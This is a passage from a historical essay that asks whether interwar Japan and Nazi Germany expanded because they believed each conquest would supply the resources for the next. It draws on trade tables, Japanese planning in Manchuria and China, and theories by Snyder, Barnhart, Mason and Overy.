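| Oil | About 90 percent | United States 79 percent of imports by value in 1939, Dutch East Indies 12 percent, Borneo and Singapore 3 percent |
| Scrap iron and steel | 55 percent of supply in 1939 | United States 85 percent of imports, British Empire 8 percent |
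| Iron ore | More than 80 percent of supply in 1939 | Korea, Manchukuo and China 22 percent of imports; much of the rest from British Malaya and the Philippines |
| Rubber | All | British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies |
| Raw cotton | Nearly all | United States and British India |

The percentages for suppliers come from the trade statistics in Okazaki and Okubo, and the figure for oil dependence from Barnhart. Other estimates differ, partly because they count different sources as Japan's own. Wada, in *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, says that on the eve of the Pacific war Japan supplied only 7 percent of its oil and iron ore, a quarter of its salt, which the chemical industry needed, and none of its bauxite, the ore of aluminum. Time magazine estimated that Japan used 28 million barrels of oil a year and could command 7.5 million, or 27 percent, including synthetic fuel and oil from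 Manchukuo, Formosa and Sakhalin.

Japanese steelmakers melted down scrap instead of smelting all their iron from ore. They therefore needed fewer blast furnaces and less coking coal, but they depended on American scrap dealers.

Japan turned much of the cotton it imported into cloth for export, which helped pay for oil and metal. Raw silk, sold mostly to Americans, made up 25 to 30 percent of exports. Japan could therefore buy what it lacked only as long as its customers, above all the United States and the British Empire, kept buying from it. In 1933, Britain began to close colonial markets to Japanese textiles to protect the mills of Lancashire.

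### Manchuria

Japan already had a strong position in Manchuria in the 1920s. It had taken over Russia's leases there in 1905, it ran the main railway in the south, and its Kwantung Army guarded the line. A warlord who cooperated with Japan, Zhang Zuolin, controlled the Chinese territory beyond the railway.

This was not enough for the total war officers. On March 1, 1928, members of one of their study groups met to discuss Manchuria. Summing up, Tojo said that the army's main task was to prepare for war with the Soviet Union, which first required complete political control of Manchuria, and that China itself mattered only as a source of raw materials. When someone asked whether Japan needed Manchuria for its resources, he replied, "Exactly." The group thought the continent-sized United States could live on its own materials and had no need to fight in Asia, but they wanted a defensive plan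 in case it did.

Three months later a member of the group had Zhang assassinated. Ishiwara joined the Kwantung Army's staff the same year. In September 1931 he and Itagaki Seishiro, another Issekikai member, staged the railway explosion that gave the army its excuse to invade. The army minister had heard that something was coming and sent a general to prevent it, but the general sympathized with the plotters and made sure he was too late.

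Smethurst, following the historian Kawada Minoru, argues that officers were planning the invasion before the Depression began. The March 1928 meeting took place a year and a half before the Wall Street crash. Some writers have treated the invasion as a response to the Depression's damage to Japan's exports, but American tariffs never applied to raw silk, Japan's largest export to the United States. The Depression probably did make the public more willing to accept the conquest.

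The best-known opponents of the army's approach were Shidehara Kijuro, the foreign minister, and Takahashi Korekiyo, who served as finance minister seven times. Both wanted to keep Japan's existing rights in Manchuria, but they feared that taking the whole region would antagonize Britain and the United States, which sold Japan much of what its army and industry used.

Takahashi also objected on economic grounds. Japan was short of capital and needed it to buy raw materials abroad, especially American oil. Money spent on Manchurian mines and railways could not buy oil, so he thought the venture weakened Japan militarily as well as economically. In effect, he was arguing that what Japan gained from Manchuria would be worth less than the cost of extracting it, at least while Japan was still building the mines and railways.

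The early history of Manchukuo supports him. From 1932 to 1936, the Kwantung Army concentrated on suppressing resistance and building infrastructure and a currency system. It distrusted businessmen, and its staff had declared in December 1931 that Japanese capitalists would not be allowed to monopolize the profits. Instead, it gave each strategic industry to one state-supervised "special corporation." *Strategies and Organizations for Managing "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere"* (Okazaki, 2013) explains that the state often paid for its shares in these corporations with property seized from the old Manchurian regime, while the South Manchuria Railway brought in capital from Japan.

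Manchuria had a great deal of coal and much low-grade iron ore, but little good coking coal and hardly any oil that Japan knew how to reach. In 1939, eight years after the invasion, Manchuria provided less than 1 percent of Japan's petroleum imports. The conquest also gave Japan a long land border with the Soviet Union. The total war officers, who had wanted Manchuria as a base for a war against the Soviet Union, now needed more troops and weapons to protect it.

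### The push into North China

Early in 1933 the Kwantung Army crossed Manchuria's old boundary, invaded the neighboring province of Jehol, and advanced toward the Great Wall. A truce in May let Japan keep its conquests. Over the next three years, army officers tried to detach the provinces around Beijing from the Chinese government.

The Japanese army wanted North China for two reasons. A friendly regime there would protect Manchukuo's southern flank if Japan fought the Soviet Union, and the region had the high-quality iron ore and coking coal that Manchuria lacked. Okazaki concludes that the occupation of Manchuria itself created this ambition.

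Local officers again took the lead. In May 1935 a colonel in Tianjin had several pro-Japanese newspaper editors killed, blamed Chinese extremists, and used the murders to obtain a neutral zone along the Manchurian border. The army promoted him to major general. In December the Kwantung Army set up a puppet government near Beijing. Meanwhile, China had adopted a new currency under British guidance, and its success made Chinese leaders more confident about resisting. Japanese officers resented that it circulated in the area they were trying to control.

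The army leadership in Tokyo disliked the Kwantung Army's independence but would not order it to stop. According to the Japanese historians whom Smethurst cites, the leadership instead enlarged Japan's separate garrison at Tianjin to keep the Kwantung Army out of North China. This put more Japanese soldiers near Beijing, where the war of 1937 began.

Takahashi, the finance minister, doubted that conquest would pay and was still fighting the military budget. In November 1935 he warned that the army would lose the public's trust if it kept demanding unreasonable sums. Rebel officers murdered him on February 26, 1936, during a failed coup. Six months earlier, an officer from a rival faction had killed Nagata, the planner who wanted to prepare for conquest methodically.

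### The five-year plans of 1936–1937

Ishiwara moved to the General Staff in August 1935. He was alarmed that the Soviet Union, under its second five-year plan, was building up industry on its side of the Manchukuo border faster than Japan was on the other side.

Kurono (1999), in *昭和十年代初めにおける国防国策の策定*, an article on defense policymaking, describes Ishiwara's proposed strategy as "first north, then south." Japan would check the Soviet Union and exclude Britain from East Asia before preparing for the decisive war with the United States. The navy opposed him because it wanted to concentrate on the United States, its own likely enemy. In August 1936 the five senior ministers accepted parts of both programs. Citizendium's *Kanji Ishiwara* summarizes their policy as naval supremacy in the western Pacific, a stronger army in Manchukuo and Korea, and gradual, peaceful expansion into Southeast Asia.

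Ishiwara set up a small research institute under Miyazaki Masayoshi, an economic researcher from the South Manchuria Railway, to work out what Japan would need. Its draft of July 1936 became the basis for a five-year plan for Manchukuo in January 1937 and a larger plan for both countries in May. The table gives the main targets and what the two countries had produced by the end of the plan:

| Product | Japan, 1936 output | 1941 target, Japan | 1941 target, Manchukuo | 1941 output, Japan | 1941 output, Manchukuo |
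|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel products | 4.3 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| Pig iron | 2.2 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Iron ore | 1.3 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Coal | 47.9 | 72.0 | 38.0 | 62.4 | 24.5 |
| Heavy oil | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

(Millions of tons; heavy oil in millions of kiloliters. Figures from Okazaki and Okubo.)

The planners wanted Manchukuo to grow from a supplier of coal and iron into an industrial country that could also build 3,000 aircraft a year. It came closest to its target in coal, reaching about 65 percent, compared with 35 percent in pig iron and 15 percent in steel. Japan's own steel output was only about 1 percent higher in 1941 than in 1936, although the plan had called for an increase of more than 60 percent. Japanese aircraft production came much closer to its target because the armed forces gave it priority. Japan built 6,260 aircraft in 1941,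 nearly five times the 1936 figure and close to the target of 7,000.

The plans had weaknesses even before the fighting near Beijing began. When the Kwantung Army invited leading businessmen to comment on the Manchurian plan, Ayukawa Yoshisuke, the head of the Nissan group, said that its targets were inconsistent with one another. The army then asked him to run the program. Late in 1937 he moved Nissan's holding company to Manchukuo, where it became the Manchuria Heavy Industries Development Company and took charge of the special corporations in heavy industry.

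The plans also depended on foreign trade. When Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro's cabinet accepted the Japanese half in June 1937, the finance and commerce ministers insisted that the country keep its international payments in balance as it expanded capacity. New steelworks needed foreign machinery, which Japan had to buy with dollars and pounds. It would have to import more for several years before it could import less. It could do this only in peacetime and with the cooperation of the countries it wanted to stop relying on.

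In *Japan's Economic Planning and Mobilization in Wartime, 1930s–1940s*, Miwa doubts that the Japanese government was ever competent to direct resources as its plans implied. If he is right, a good part of the shortfall would have occurred without a war. But the China war still explains much of the shortfall, because it began within weeks of the cabinet's decision and took materials the plans had assigned to new factories.

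### Why Ishiwara opposed the war in China

On the night of July 7, 1937, Japanese and Chinese troops exchanged fire near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing. Smethurst holds the Japanese regimental commander, Mutaguchi Renya, responsible for turning the skirmish into a larger operation. This time, however, local officers did not decide the outcome alone. The army debated its response for some time, and Ishiwara, by then in charge of operations at the General Staff, argued against sending more troops.

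His reasons were largely economic. The country south and west of Beijing was crowded farmland with few of the minerals that Japan needed. Occupying it would take a large army, and the men, steel and fuel would be diverted from preparations for war with the Soviet Union. Manchukuo was supposed to become the industrial base for that war, and its five-year plan was only months old. A long campaign in China would use up the materials before the base was built.

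Ishiwara had once expected the mainland's resources to sustain Japan through a long war. By 1937 he seems to have given more weight to what it would take to get them. He also wanted an eventual league of Asian states under Japanese leadership, and a war against China, the largest of those states, could only make that harder to achieve.

His case was stronger for the Yangtze valley than for north China, which had the ore and coking coal that Manchukuo lacked. But Japan could not easily take one without the other. Once fighting began around Beijing, the Chinese government chose to widen it, and by August the two armies were fighting in Shanghai.

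Konoe, the foreign minister Hirota Koki and Ishiwara's own superiors overruled him. The Kwantung Army thought a short campaign in China would secure its rear for the war with the Soviet Union. Both sides therefore had the Soviet Union in mind as the enemy, and they differed mainly over how long China would hold out. The army removed Ishiwara from the General Staff that autumn. Japanese troops took Nanjing, the Chinese capital, in December, but the Chinese government moved inland and fought on.

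Ishiwara was in a weak position to demand obedience and restraint, since he owed his reputation to an unauthorized invasion. In 1931 he had shown younger officers that they could start a campaign on their own and be promoted for it.

### What the war consumed

In October 1937 the government merged the Resources Bureau with another agency to form the Planning Board. According to the National Diet Library's *Total National Mobilization*, the board drew up the plans for production and mobilization. Officers had wanted such a body since 1918, but Japan was already at war when it was formed, and its first job was to ration scarce goods.

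The cabinet decided in December that North China's economy should complement those of Japan and Manchukuo. A new holding company, the North China Development Company, was to channel Japanese money into railways, power stations, mines and salt works. The government supplied half of its 350 million yen of capital, mostly in the form of assets Japan had seized. The army controlled only the main cities, the railways and the land near them. Chinese Nationalists and Communists held most of the countryside, on which the towns depended, so Japan could mine coal and ore in places but could not run a regional economy as it had hoped to do in Manchukuo.

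The war in China also hurt Manchukuo by taking away much of the equipment that Japan needed to develop it. When Japan began rationing materials in 1938, it sent less machinery and steel to Manchukuo and asked for more coal and iron in return. Manchukuo had to adopt the same kind of rationing a year later. Its planners dropped the aim of building a full range of war industries, including cars and aircraft, and concentrated on raw and basic materials.

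Foreign governments slowly made matters worse. Australia banned exports of iron ore to Japan in May 1938, and France stopped them from Indochina in September. The United States asked its firms in June 1938 not to sell aircraft parts and bombs to Japan, and in 1939 gave notice that it would end the two countries' trade treaty. Japan could still buy American oil and scrap, and it bought more than ever. Scrap imports from the United States rose from 1.03 million tons in 1936 to 2.18 million in 1939, or from 31 to 47 percent of all the scrap Japan used. Manchukuo and occupied China together supplied 28,000 tons.

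Japan was now using American materials to fight for self-sufficiency. Officials saw the danger, and a Planning Board committee studied the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy. The historian Akio Watanabe, cited by Okazaki and Okubo, argues that the mild American measures strengthened the hardliners in Tokyo, who thought that Japan could endure sanctions briefly and become self-sufficient in the long run by taking the Western colonies in Southeast Asia.

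### The turn south in 1940

The Dutch East Indies had oil and bauxite, British Malaya had rubber, tin and iron ore, and Indochina had rubber and rice. Until the summer of 1940, those colonies had strong protectors. Then Germany overran France and the Netherlands, whose government went into exile, and Britain seemed likely to fall next.

In late July the government and the high command agreed to use force in Southeast Asia if a good opportunity arose. Okazaki traces both of their stated reasons to the war in China. Japan wanted to close the supply route to the Chinese government through Indochina. It also wanted Southeast Asia's oil and rubber, which Japan, Manchukuo and China lacked. Japan had gone into China partly to make Manchukuo secure, and winning that war was now part of its reason for expanding south.

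Few influential people objected. Admiral Yonai Mitsumasa, who had resisted an alliance with Germany, lost the premiership that month when the army withdrew its minister from his cabinet. Smethurst notes that Japan's leaders offered little organized resistance after 1937. Shidehara and others who had favored cooperation with Britain and America had left politics, and the assassinations of 1936 had made the rest careful. Mid-level officers had started the earlier campaigns, but the top military and civilian leaders made the decisions of 1940 together.

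Japanese troops entered northern Indochina in September, and Japan signed its alliance with Germany and Italy a few days later. Occupying northern Indochina gave Japan air bases and closed a supply route, but it provided no oil. The United States had already begun to require licenses for exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap, and it now extended the controls to all iron and steel scrap. American scrap deliveries to Japan fell by half in 1940 and almost to nothing in 1941. Early in 1941 Washington added copper, brass, zinc, nickel and potash to the controls.

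Japan tried to get oil from the Dutch East Indies by negotiation. The colonial government sold Japan somewhat more than before but, with British encouragement, refused the much larger quantities Tokyo demanded. By mid-1941 Japan had troops within reach of Southeast Asia's resources but did not control them, and it had lost its main foreign source of scrap metal.

### Did conquest feed conquest?

In one sense, conquest did build on itself. Manchuria gave the army a base from which to enter North China, along with coal and pig iron. North China added better ore and coking coal. Steelmakers could use pig iron instead of scrap, so without these gains Japan would have found it harder to replace American scrap.

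But each conquest added more to Japan's motive for another than to its means of carrying one out. If the conquered territory had supplied what Japan needed for further expansion, its purchases from the United States should have fallen as that territory grew. Instead, its scrap purchases more than doubled between 1936 and 1939, and nearly four-fifths of its imported oil still came from America. Some of the increase in scrap purchases reflected industrial growth, which would have required more metal even in peacetime, but the war in China accounts for much of the rest.

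The model in *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2014) helps explain why Japan kept expanding. An industrializing country needs imported raw materials, which a stronger rival can blockade. The country can attack a weaker neighbor that has the materials. If it captures enough of them, a blockade can do it little harm. If it captures only some, its growing industry may still need more imports every year, and it may then attack the rival as well. Japan after 1931 resembles the second case, since Manchuria and North China had coal and iron but not the oil and rubber that Japan also lacked.

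In the model, attacking the neighbor takes few or no resources and always succeeds. Ishiwara objected in 1937 that this was untrue of China. The campaign there raised Japan's need for fuel and metal, so conquest could make Japan less self-sufficient even where the conquered land had useful resources.

The government's own planners judged the results similarly. In July 1941 the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) stated that Japan had been trying to become self-sufficient since the war with China began, but that this had so far "proven impossible." The planners blamed Japan's long dependence on the British and American economies. They also blamed the war in Europe for cutting off German machinery, and the policy of a new order in East Asia for making it harder to buy oil from the Dutch.

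## Was the belief a cause of expansion or an excuse for it?

German and Japanese leaders talked constantly about food, ore and oil, but a government that wants its neighbor's land for other reasons will also claim to need resources. Other evidence is needed to show that the belief in cumulative conquest influenced what the leaders did. If it did, they should have made the same arguments in secret as in public, and the belief should help predict which territories they took and when. People who doubted that conquest would benefit their country should also have tended to oppose it.

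### How well the belief passes these tests

Leaders in both countries made the argument in secret. Hitler began the November 1937 meeting by saying that other countries would bring the subject before a full cabinet, but that he had kept it from his own because it was so important. Hossbach recorded that Hitler asked the few men present to treat his remarks as his last will and testament if he died.

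But Hitler still had people to persuade. The service chiefs had come to complain about steel, and he had written the 1936 memorandum to overcome resistance in his economics ministry. The Second Book, which he never published, is better evidence of sincerity. So are the discussions of Manchuria's resources that members of the Japanese study group held among themselves in March 1928.

The belief predicts the choice of territory fairly well. Each of Japan's main targets had materials that the previous one lacked, ending with the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia. Hitler preferred land in Europe to the colonies Germany had lost after the First World War. A leader who mainly wanted prestige might have tried hard to get those colonies back. Hitler also expected Britain to offer at most another country's colony, such as Portuguese Angola.

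The belief that conquest builds on itself is less useful for predicting when Germany and Japan expanded. According to The New York Review of Books, Hitler told Austrian sympathizers in 1936 that he opposed outright annexation because Bavaria had taken fifty years to integrate with Germany and Austria would take a hundred and fifty. He annexed Austria two years later. Japan entered Indochina after France had fallen, when the risk was low. But a government that held this belief would also wait for good opportunities, so the timing is only weak evidence that the belief did not cause expansion.

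The doubters mostly did oppose expansion. Stephen Gross's *Export Empire*, in a passage reposted in *There were competing factions in the Third Reich's government*, describes the choices Hitler faced in 1936. Carl Goerdeler, the mayor of Leipzig and a former price commissioner, wanted Germany to devalue the mark and return to the world market. Schacht wanted to keep trade controls but export more and strictly limit arms spending. The Nuremberg judgment, reproduced by PHDN, found that Schacht had opposed the Four-Year Plan and Göring's appointment to run it. But Schacht also hoped for a German economic bloc in Europe and the return of the colonies, so he objected more to the pace of rearmament than to expansion.

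In Japan, the doubters and the total war officers often agreed about what a future war would be like. *The Grand Strategy of Japan, 1919-1941* (2020), a blog essay, describes "internationalists" among civilian and naval moderates who accepted that the next great war would be total. They concluded that Japan could not win such a war alone and therefore could not risk expanding. They wanted Japan to rely on an international order whose members would jointly resist anyone who threatened it. The total war officers favored expansion because they thought conquest could make Japan strong enough to win alone.

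A weakness of this test is that people can adopt whatever doubts suit the policy they already prefer. Ishiwara's case is harder to dismiss on those grounds. He wanted a Japanese-led Asia in 1937 as much as he had in 1931, but he tried to stop the war in China because he thought it would use up more resources than it yielded.

### Racial ideology and settlement

The economic argument came second in both of Hitler's main secret statements. In 1937 he told the service chiefs that German policy aimed to protect and enlarge the racial community, and was therefore a question of space. He compared autarky with trade only after that. He began the 1936 memorandum by describing politics as a struggle for life between peoples. He called Bolshevism an attempt to replace humanity's leaders with "world-wide Jewry," and gave the economy no purpose except to serve the struggle. He also asked for a law that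 would make all Jews liable for any damage that individual Jews did to the German economy.

Much of the economic reasoning depended on racial premises. Hitler refused to slow rearmament because he wanted a larger population, armed for a war he considered unavoidable. For economic reasons, he thought he had to take land to achieve this.

The racial aim and the belief that conquest builds on itself imply different treatment of conquered people. A conqueror who wants output needs the inhabitants to keep working. Hitler told the chiefs that Germany needed farmland rather than population, and he cited the British Empire, whose subjects outnumbered the people of Britain nine to one, as a warning. His plan to expel three million Czechs and Austrians follows from the racial aim, but it would have wasted labor. In practice, Germany kept the Czech arms workers working because it needed what they made.

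The comparison with Japan suggests that racial ideology was not necessary for the belief. Japanese officers had their own ideas about Japan's right to lead Asia, but they reached similar conclusions about blockade and territory without Hitler's theory of a Jewish conspiracy. The memory of the blockade was not enough by itself either, since Stresemann had lived through it and chose trade. In Germany, racial ideology does more to explain why the advocates of conquest prevailed than why anyone argued for conquest.

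In *Solicitous dictatorship*, Tooze denies that the Nazi regime seriously expected war to pay for itself, either before or after 1939. In his view, it meant to take a great deal from occupied countries but expected an overall loss, which it accepted because it saw history as struggle. He was replying to the historian Götz Aly, who had claimed that plunder covered most of the cost of Hitler's wars.

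Hitler sometimes spoke as if conquest would be profitable. Blusiewicz quotes him as saying in March 1942 that either German taxpayers or the profits of the occupied east would have to cover the debts from rearmament, and that it should obviously be the east. Tooze dismisses such talk as mere rhetoric, and he is probably right that Germany's financial managers knew better. But a conquest can lose money and still make later conquests easier. Hitler could have expected to spend more on taking Ukraine than Germany would ever earn from it and still have thought that its grain would let Germany survive the next blockade. If he thought that struggle never ended, he had more reason to care whether each gain would help with the next.

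### Mason, Overy and the crisis of 1939

Timothy Mason argued that the main cause of war in 1939 lay inside Germany. By 1938 the state was ordering more weapons and public works than the country had workers to build, while people with steady wages wanted more consumer goods. The regime could have cut consumption sharply, but Mason thought it was afraid to because millions of industrial workers had supported the left before 1933. Conquest would bring in foreign labor and materials without requiring much more from Germans.

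Blusiewicz gives some good evidence for this argument. Employers evaded wage limits by paying bonuses, and labor officials reported discontent whenever the state tried to enforce the limits. A 1938 law let the state conscript workers, and 1.3 million people had worked under it by the end of 1939. A harsher decree, issued three days after the invasion of Poland, provoked so much anger that the government canceled it within two months.

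Historians often class Richard Overy, Mason's main critic, as an "intentionalist." *Populo Spring 2019* (2019) defines intentionalists as those who stress the responsibility of Hitler and his circle for planning and carrying out a program of expansion. In *The Nazi Economy*, Overy argues that Hitler concluded from the First World War that Germany should prepare more systematically for another major war and win it, rather than avoid one. In this view, the shortages came from preparations Hitler had chosen to make.

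Overy saw strain in the German economy of 1939 but no crisis. According to *The timing of the war suited the Allies economically, not Germany*, a forum post that summarizes his case, the government was containing inflation by encouraging people to save and holding down consumption. Some of Blusiewicz's own figures support Overy. Consumers' share of national output fell from 72 percent in 1935 to 54 percent in 1939, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government was too frightened to restrict consumption. But output was growing quickly, so workers were mostly forgoing an increase in consumption rather than consuming less than before.

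In *The domestic dynamics of Nazi conquests* (1995), Mason answered his critics by pointing out that the war of 1939 was a disaster by Hitler's own standards. Germany was fighting Britain, which *Mein Kampf* had warned against, and was doing so years before 1943–1945, the period Hitler had named as the best time. If Hitler was carrying out a program, it had gone badly wrong, most likely because he misjudged Britain. According to the forum post, Overy thinks the documents show that Hitler was anxious to avoid war with the western powers that year.

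Overy's view that no crisis forced Hitler into war in 1939 is more convincing than Mason's view, particularly since Ritschl found that the worst shortage of foreign exchange had already passed. Mason's evidence on labor still helps explain why waiting looked unattractive. But his account does not explain why Hitler wanted Russian land in 1928, when Germany had many unemployed workers.

Both accounts also depend on the belief that conquest builds on itself. A shortage of labor gives a government a reason to attack its neighbor only if it expects the neighbor's people to work for it; otherwise, the shortage is a reason to build fewer tanks. According to the forum post, Overy too thinks Hitler expected the Czech lands and Poland to sustain rearmament.

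### The army and the navy in Japan

In *Japan Prepares for Total War*, Barnhart tested the common view that economic weakness drove Japan to war. He concluded that internal politics, above all the rivalry between army and navy, did far more to cause war with the United States than Japan's economic condition or American pressure did.

The rivalry mattered because nobody could overrule either service. Barnhart told ChinaTalk that the constitution made the emperor responsible for defense, but he was a figurehead, so the army and navy were in charge. The prime minister had no say. The 1936 compromise gave each service part of its program, which committed Japan to preparing against both the Soviet Union and the United States. Japan therefore had to import more steel and fuel than either plan alone would have required.

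The army was divided too. Barnhart contrasts the total war officers with the Imperial Way faction, which did not expect Japan ever to match the Western economies and took little interest in self-sufficiency. This faction planned to attack the Soviet Union in 1936 and wanted to cripple the Chinese Nationalists first to make Manchuria safe. The total war officers thought it foolish to confront either country and tried to prevent both wars. In Barnhart's account, Imperial Way hotheads set off the fighting near Beijing in 1937. Yet Tojo, one of the original total war officers, also favored striking China that summer, when he was the Kwantung Army's chief of staff.

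Some of the firmest believers that each conquest would supply resources for the next tried to stop Japan's war in China, and officers who cared much less about economics helped start it. A government that consistently followed Ishiwara's version of the belief would have spent the years after 1937 building steelworks in Manchukuo instead of fighting in China. This is strong evidence that the belief alone cannot explain what Japan did.

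Barnhart's conclusion is about how Japan came to war with the United States, and it applies less well to 1931. The army took Manchuria without needing a bargain with the navy, and its planners had discussed the region's resources for years. Even in 1940, rivalry between the army and navy helps explain why Japan would not choose between its enemies, but it is a weaker explanation of why Japan wanted the Dutch East Indies in particular, which had the oil.

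Smethurst suggests that staff officers may also have wanted war because it brought promotion. The plotters of 1931 did rise in rank afterwards, and others noticed. But an ambitious officer could have made his name in many places, so ambition does little to explain why Japan expanded where it did.

The army's claim that Japan needed a self-sufficient empire was also an argument for giving the army more power at home. Japan's parliament resisted military control of the economy, but in Manchukuo officers could run the economy without a parliament. Barnhart describes Manchukuo as their model and laboratory.

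### Snyder's theory of imperial myths

Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), built a general theory on this kind of overlap between public claims and private interests. He asked why industrial powers so often keep expanding after it stops making them safer, and he blamed the idea that a state can be secure only if it expands, which he called the central myth of empire. The myth rests on three claims, which are that gains and losses are cumulative, that attackers have the advantage, and that threats make other states cooperate.

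In Snyder's account, the myth begins with groups that each want something different, such as a colony, a fleet or protection from foreign competition. Each group would get much of the benefit of its own project, while the whole country would pay for it. No group is strong enough to get its way alone, so they trade support, which political scientists call logrolling. The resulting program contains more expansion, and creates more enemies, than any one group would have chosen. To justify it, the groups and the politicians who hold the coalition together argue that national survival requires it.

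Over time, many of those who make the argument come to believe it, and so does the public. What started as an excuse then becomes a cause of expansion, because leaders who had used the argument for convenience find it hard to retreat, even when expansion is clearly making the country less safe.

Snyder finds the same reasoning in countries with very different governments. In 1898 British officials feared that a few French explorers might seize Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and somehow dam the river. They thought this would ruin Egypt and set off a revolt, and that Britain would lose the Suez Canal, then India, and finally its whole economy. No step in the argument was plausible, but it brought Britain and France close to war.

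Countries differ in how far they pursue expansion. Snyder notes that Soviet leaders backed down when the United States proved less passive than they had assumed, while the Germans and Japanese kept expanding. Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, gives part of his explanation, which is that democracies tend to spread power among many interests, making it harder for a few of them to pass their costs on to everyone else.

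Japan fits the theory well. The 1936 compromise looks like logrolling, since it committed the country to both the army's preferred enemy and the navy's. Ishiwara also seems to have reasoned toward a conclusion he needed. He thought the United States was so greedy that war was certain, but too passive to stop Japan from collecting the resources for that war one territory at a time. Someone reasoning only about Japan's safety should have seen that these beliefs were unlikely to both be true.

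But in Japan the belief is older than the coalition. Koiso and his colleagues formed it during the First World War. Ugaki gave up four divisions partly to get a planning office, which an army looking only for an excuse to grow would hardly have done. Snyder's theory better explains why the belief spread and survived so much bad news than where it came from.

Nazi Germany is harder for him to explain. Hitler dictated his argument for land in 1928, when his party had almost no voters and he had no coalition to hold together. In 1936 these interest groups were resisting autarky rather than promoting it: many businessmen would have welcomed a return to world trade, and the steelmakers fought the plan to use German ore.

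Snyder's German case is from the early twentieth century, when advocates of a large navy argued that Britain would strangle German trade but would not seriously contest Germany's attempt to catch up at sea. Hitler grew up while such claims were circulating, so he may have sincerely believed something that an earlier coalition had found useful. Snyder's theory could then still apply to the 1930s, though this is difficult to test.

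### Security-seekers, greedy states and reassurance

A security-seeking state expands because it feels unsafe and would stop if it felt safe, while a greedy state wants territory even when it is safe. Van Evera assumes that states mainly seek security. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that the theory should again include "revisionist" states, which want to overturn the existing distribution of territory and power. The belief that conquest builds on itself can lead either kind of state to war, so it does not show which kind a state is.

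One way to judge whether the belief was a cause or an excuse is to ask what offer would have satisfied the leaders who voiced it. It is hard to think of an offer that would have satisfied Hitler. He dismissed trade treaties because nothing guaranteed that other countries would honor them, and he expected Germans to outgrow even the new land within a few generations. He may well have felt threatened, since he wrote that a Bolshevik victory would mean the annihilation of the German people. But he connected the threat to a Jewish conspiracy that did not exist, so no foreign government could have offered to end it.

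Japanese leaders varied more. Shidehara and Takahashi thought Japan could be safe with the rights it already had. Many total war officers feared a long war under blockade, which makes them look like security-seekers, although they meant to remove the danger at China's expense. Ishiwara was preparing for a final war over who would lead humanity, so no assurance about oil supplies would have satisfied him.

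Reassurance, an effort to convince another state that one will not harm it, can work on a state that wants security, if that state believes it. Reassuring even Japan was difficult. The officers worried about their imports in wartime, and an American promise to keep selling oil in peacetime did not address that. Such a promise might still have helped the ministers who were arguing against the officers, but by 1937 most of the people who could have used it had been assassinated or had retired.

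Reassuring a greedy state can make things worse, as the Munich agreement did. Outsiders could not easily have told from Hitler's words whether he was driven by greed or fear, because a greedy leader has good reason to sound frightened. The occupation of Prague was much better evidence of his motives.

Persuading a government that conquest does not pay could restrain it whether the opposite belief is a cause of its expansion or an excuse for it. Even a leader who wants land for its own sake has to find the means to take it. If Austria and the Czech lands had cost Germany more than they yielded, Hitler would have wanted Poland just as much, but he would have had fewer tanks and less foreign exchange with which to attack it. But Germany's first conquests had been profitable, so it would have been hard to argue in Berlin in 1939 that conquest did not pay.

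## Could Germany and Japan have bought what they needed?

Hitler justified taking land by claiming that trade could not meet Germany's needs, and Japan's total war officers believed much the same about Japan. A country may be unable to get foreign materials for three reasons. Producers may refuse to sell to it, it may lack the money because other countries will not buy its exports, or an enemy may stop its trade in a war. German and Japanese leaders often failed to distinguish these problems, though the remedies differ. A country that cannot sell its exports needs customers, while one that fears a blockade needs stockpiles, allies or supplies it can reach overland.

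### Closed markets after 1929

World trade shrank badly in the Depression. In 1935, after a recovery had begun, its volume was still 18 percent below the 1929 peak, according to *The Economic Weapon* (Mulder 2022), a history of sanctions between the wars. Governments made the decline worse by protecting their own producers. The United States raised its already high duties in the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act of June 1930, which especially hurt debtor countries because they needed to sell goods to Americans to repay American loans. Britain gave up free trade in 1932 and agreed with its dominions in Ottawa that summer to favor one another's goods.

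Japan's main grievance was over cotton cloth. In 1933 India, then under British rule, raised its duty on cloth from outside the empire to 75 percent. Japanese mills retaliated by boycotting Indian raw cotton, and in 1934 the two governments agreed on a quota that let Japan sell more cloth if it bought more cotton. Britain imposed textile quotas in many of its other colonies the same year. Indian growers wanted to sell to Japan throughout the dispute, but Japanese mills lost part of the market for the cloth they sold to pay for the cotton.

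Even so, Japan's exports grew. Takahashi took the country off the gold standard in December 1931, and the yen lost more than half its value against the dollar within a year. This made Japanese goods cheap abroad, which is partly why other countries put up barriers against them. Germany kept the mark overvalued, and its exports did much worse.

Industrial countries also had one advantage in these years, because the materials they bought fell further in price than the goods they sold. The first two rows below are price indices from the League of Nations' *Committee for the Study of the Problem of Raw Materials* (1937), and the third is their ratio.

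| 1929 = 100 | 1932 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of raw and partly manufactured materials | 44.0 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| Price of finished products | 64.0 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Materials that a fixed quantity of finished products could buy | 145 | 140 | 127 | 122 | 116 |

A country that exported as much machinery or cloth in 1933 as in 1929 could buy about 40 percent more raw materials with the proceeds. This advantage had shrunk by 1936, and it did not help factories that had lost their customers.

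### What the League's inquiry found

The League appointed the committee early in 1937 to examine the complaints of countries poor in raw materials. Experts from Japan and the United States took part, but the League could not get a German expert, and no Italian joined. The committee divided the complaints into two groups. Some countries said they could not get materials, or not at a fair price, even when they had the money. Others said they could not get the money.

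The committee found little to support the first complaint. Some European countries were restricting exports of scrap iron, a few colonial governments reserved mining rights for their own citizens, and agreements among producers limited the output of rubber and tin. The committee conceded that the prices of some of these controlled goods had recently risen too high, though only briefly, but it found no substantial evidence that governments were withholding materials to put pressure on other countries. It concluded that difficulties over payment "vastly transcend in importance" those over supply.

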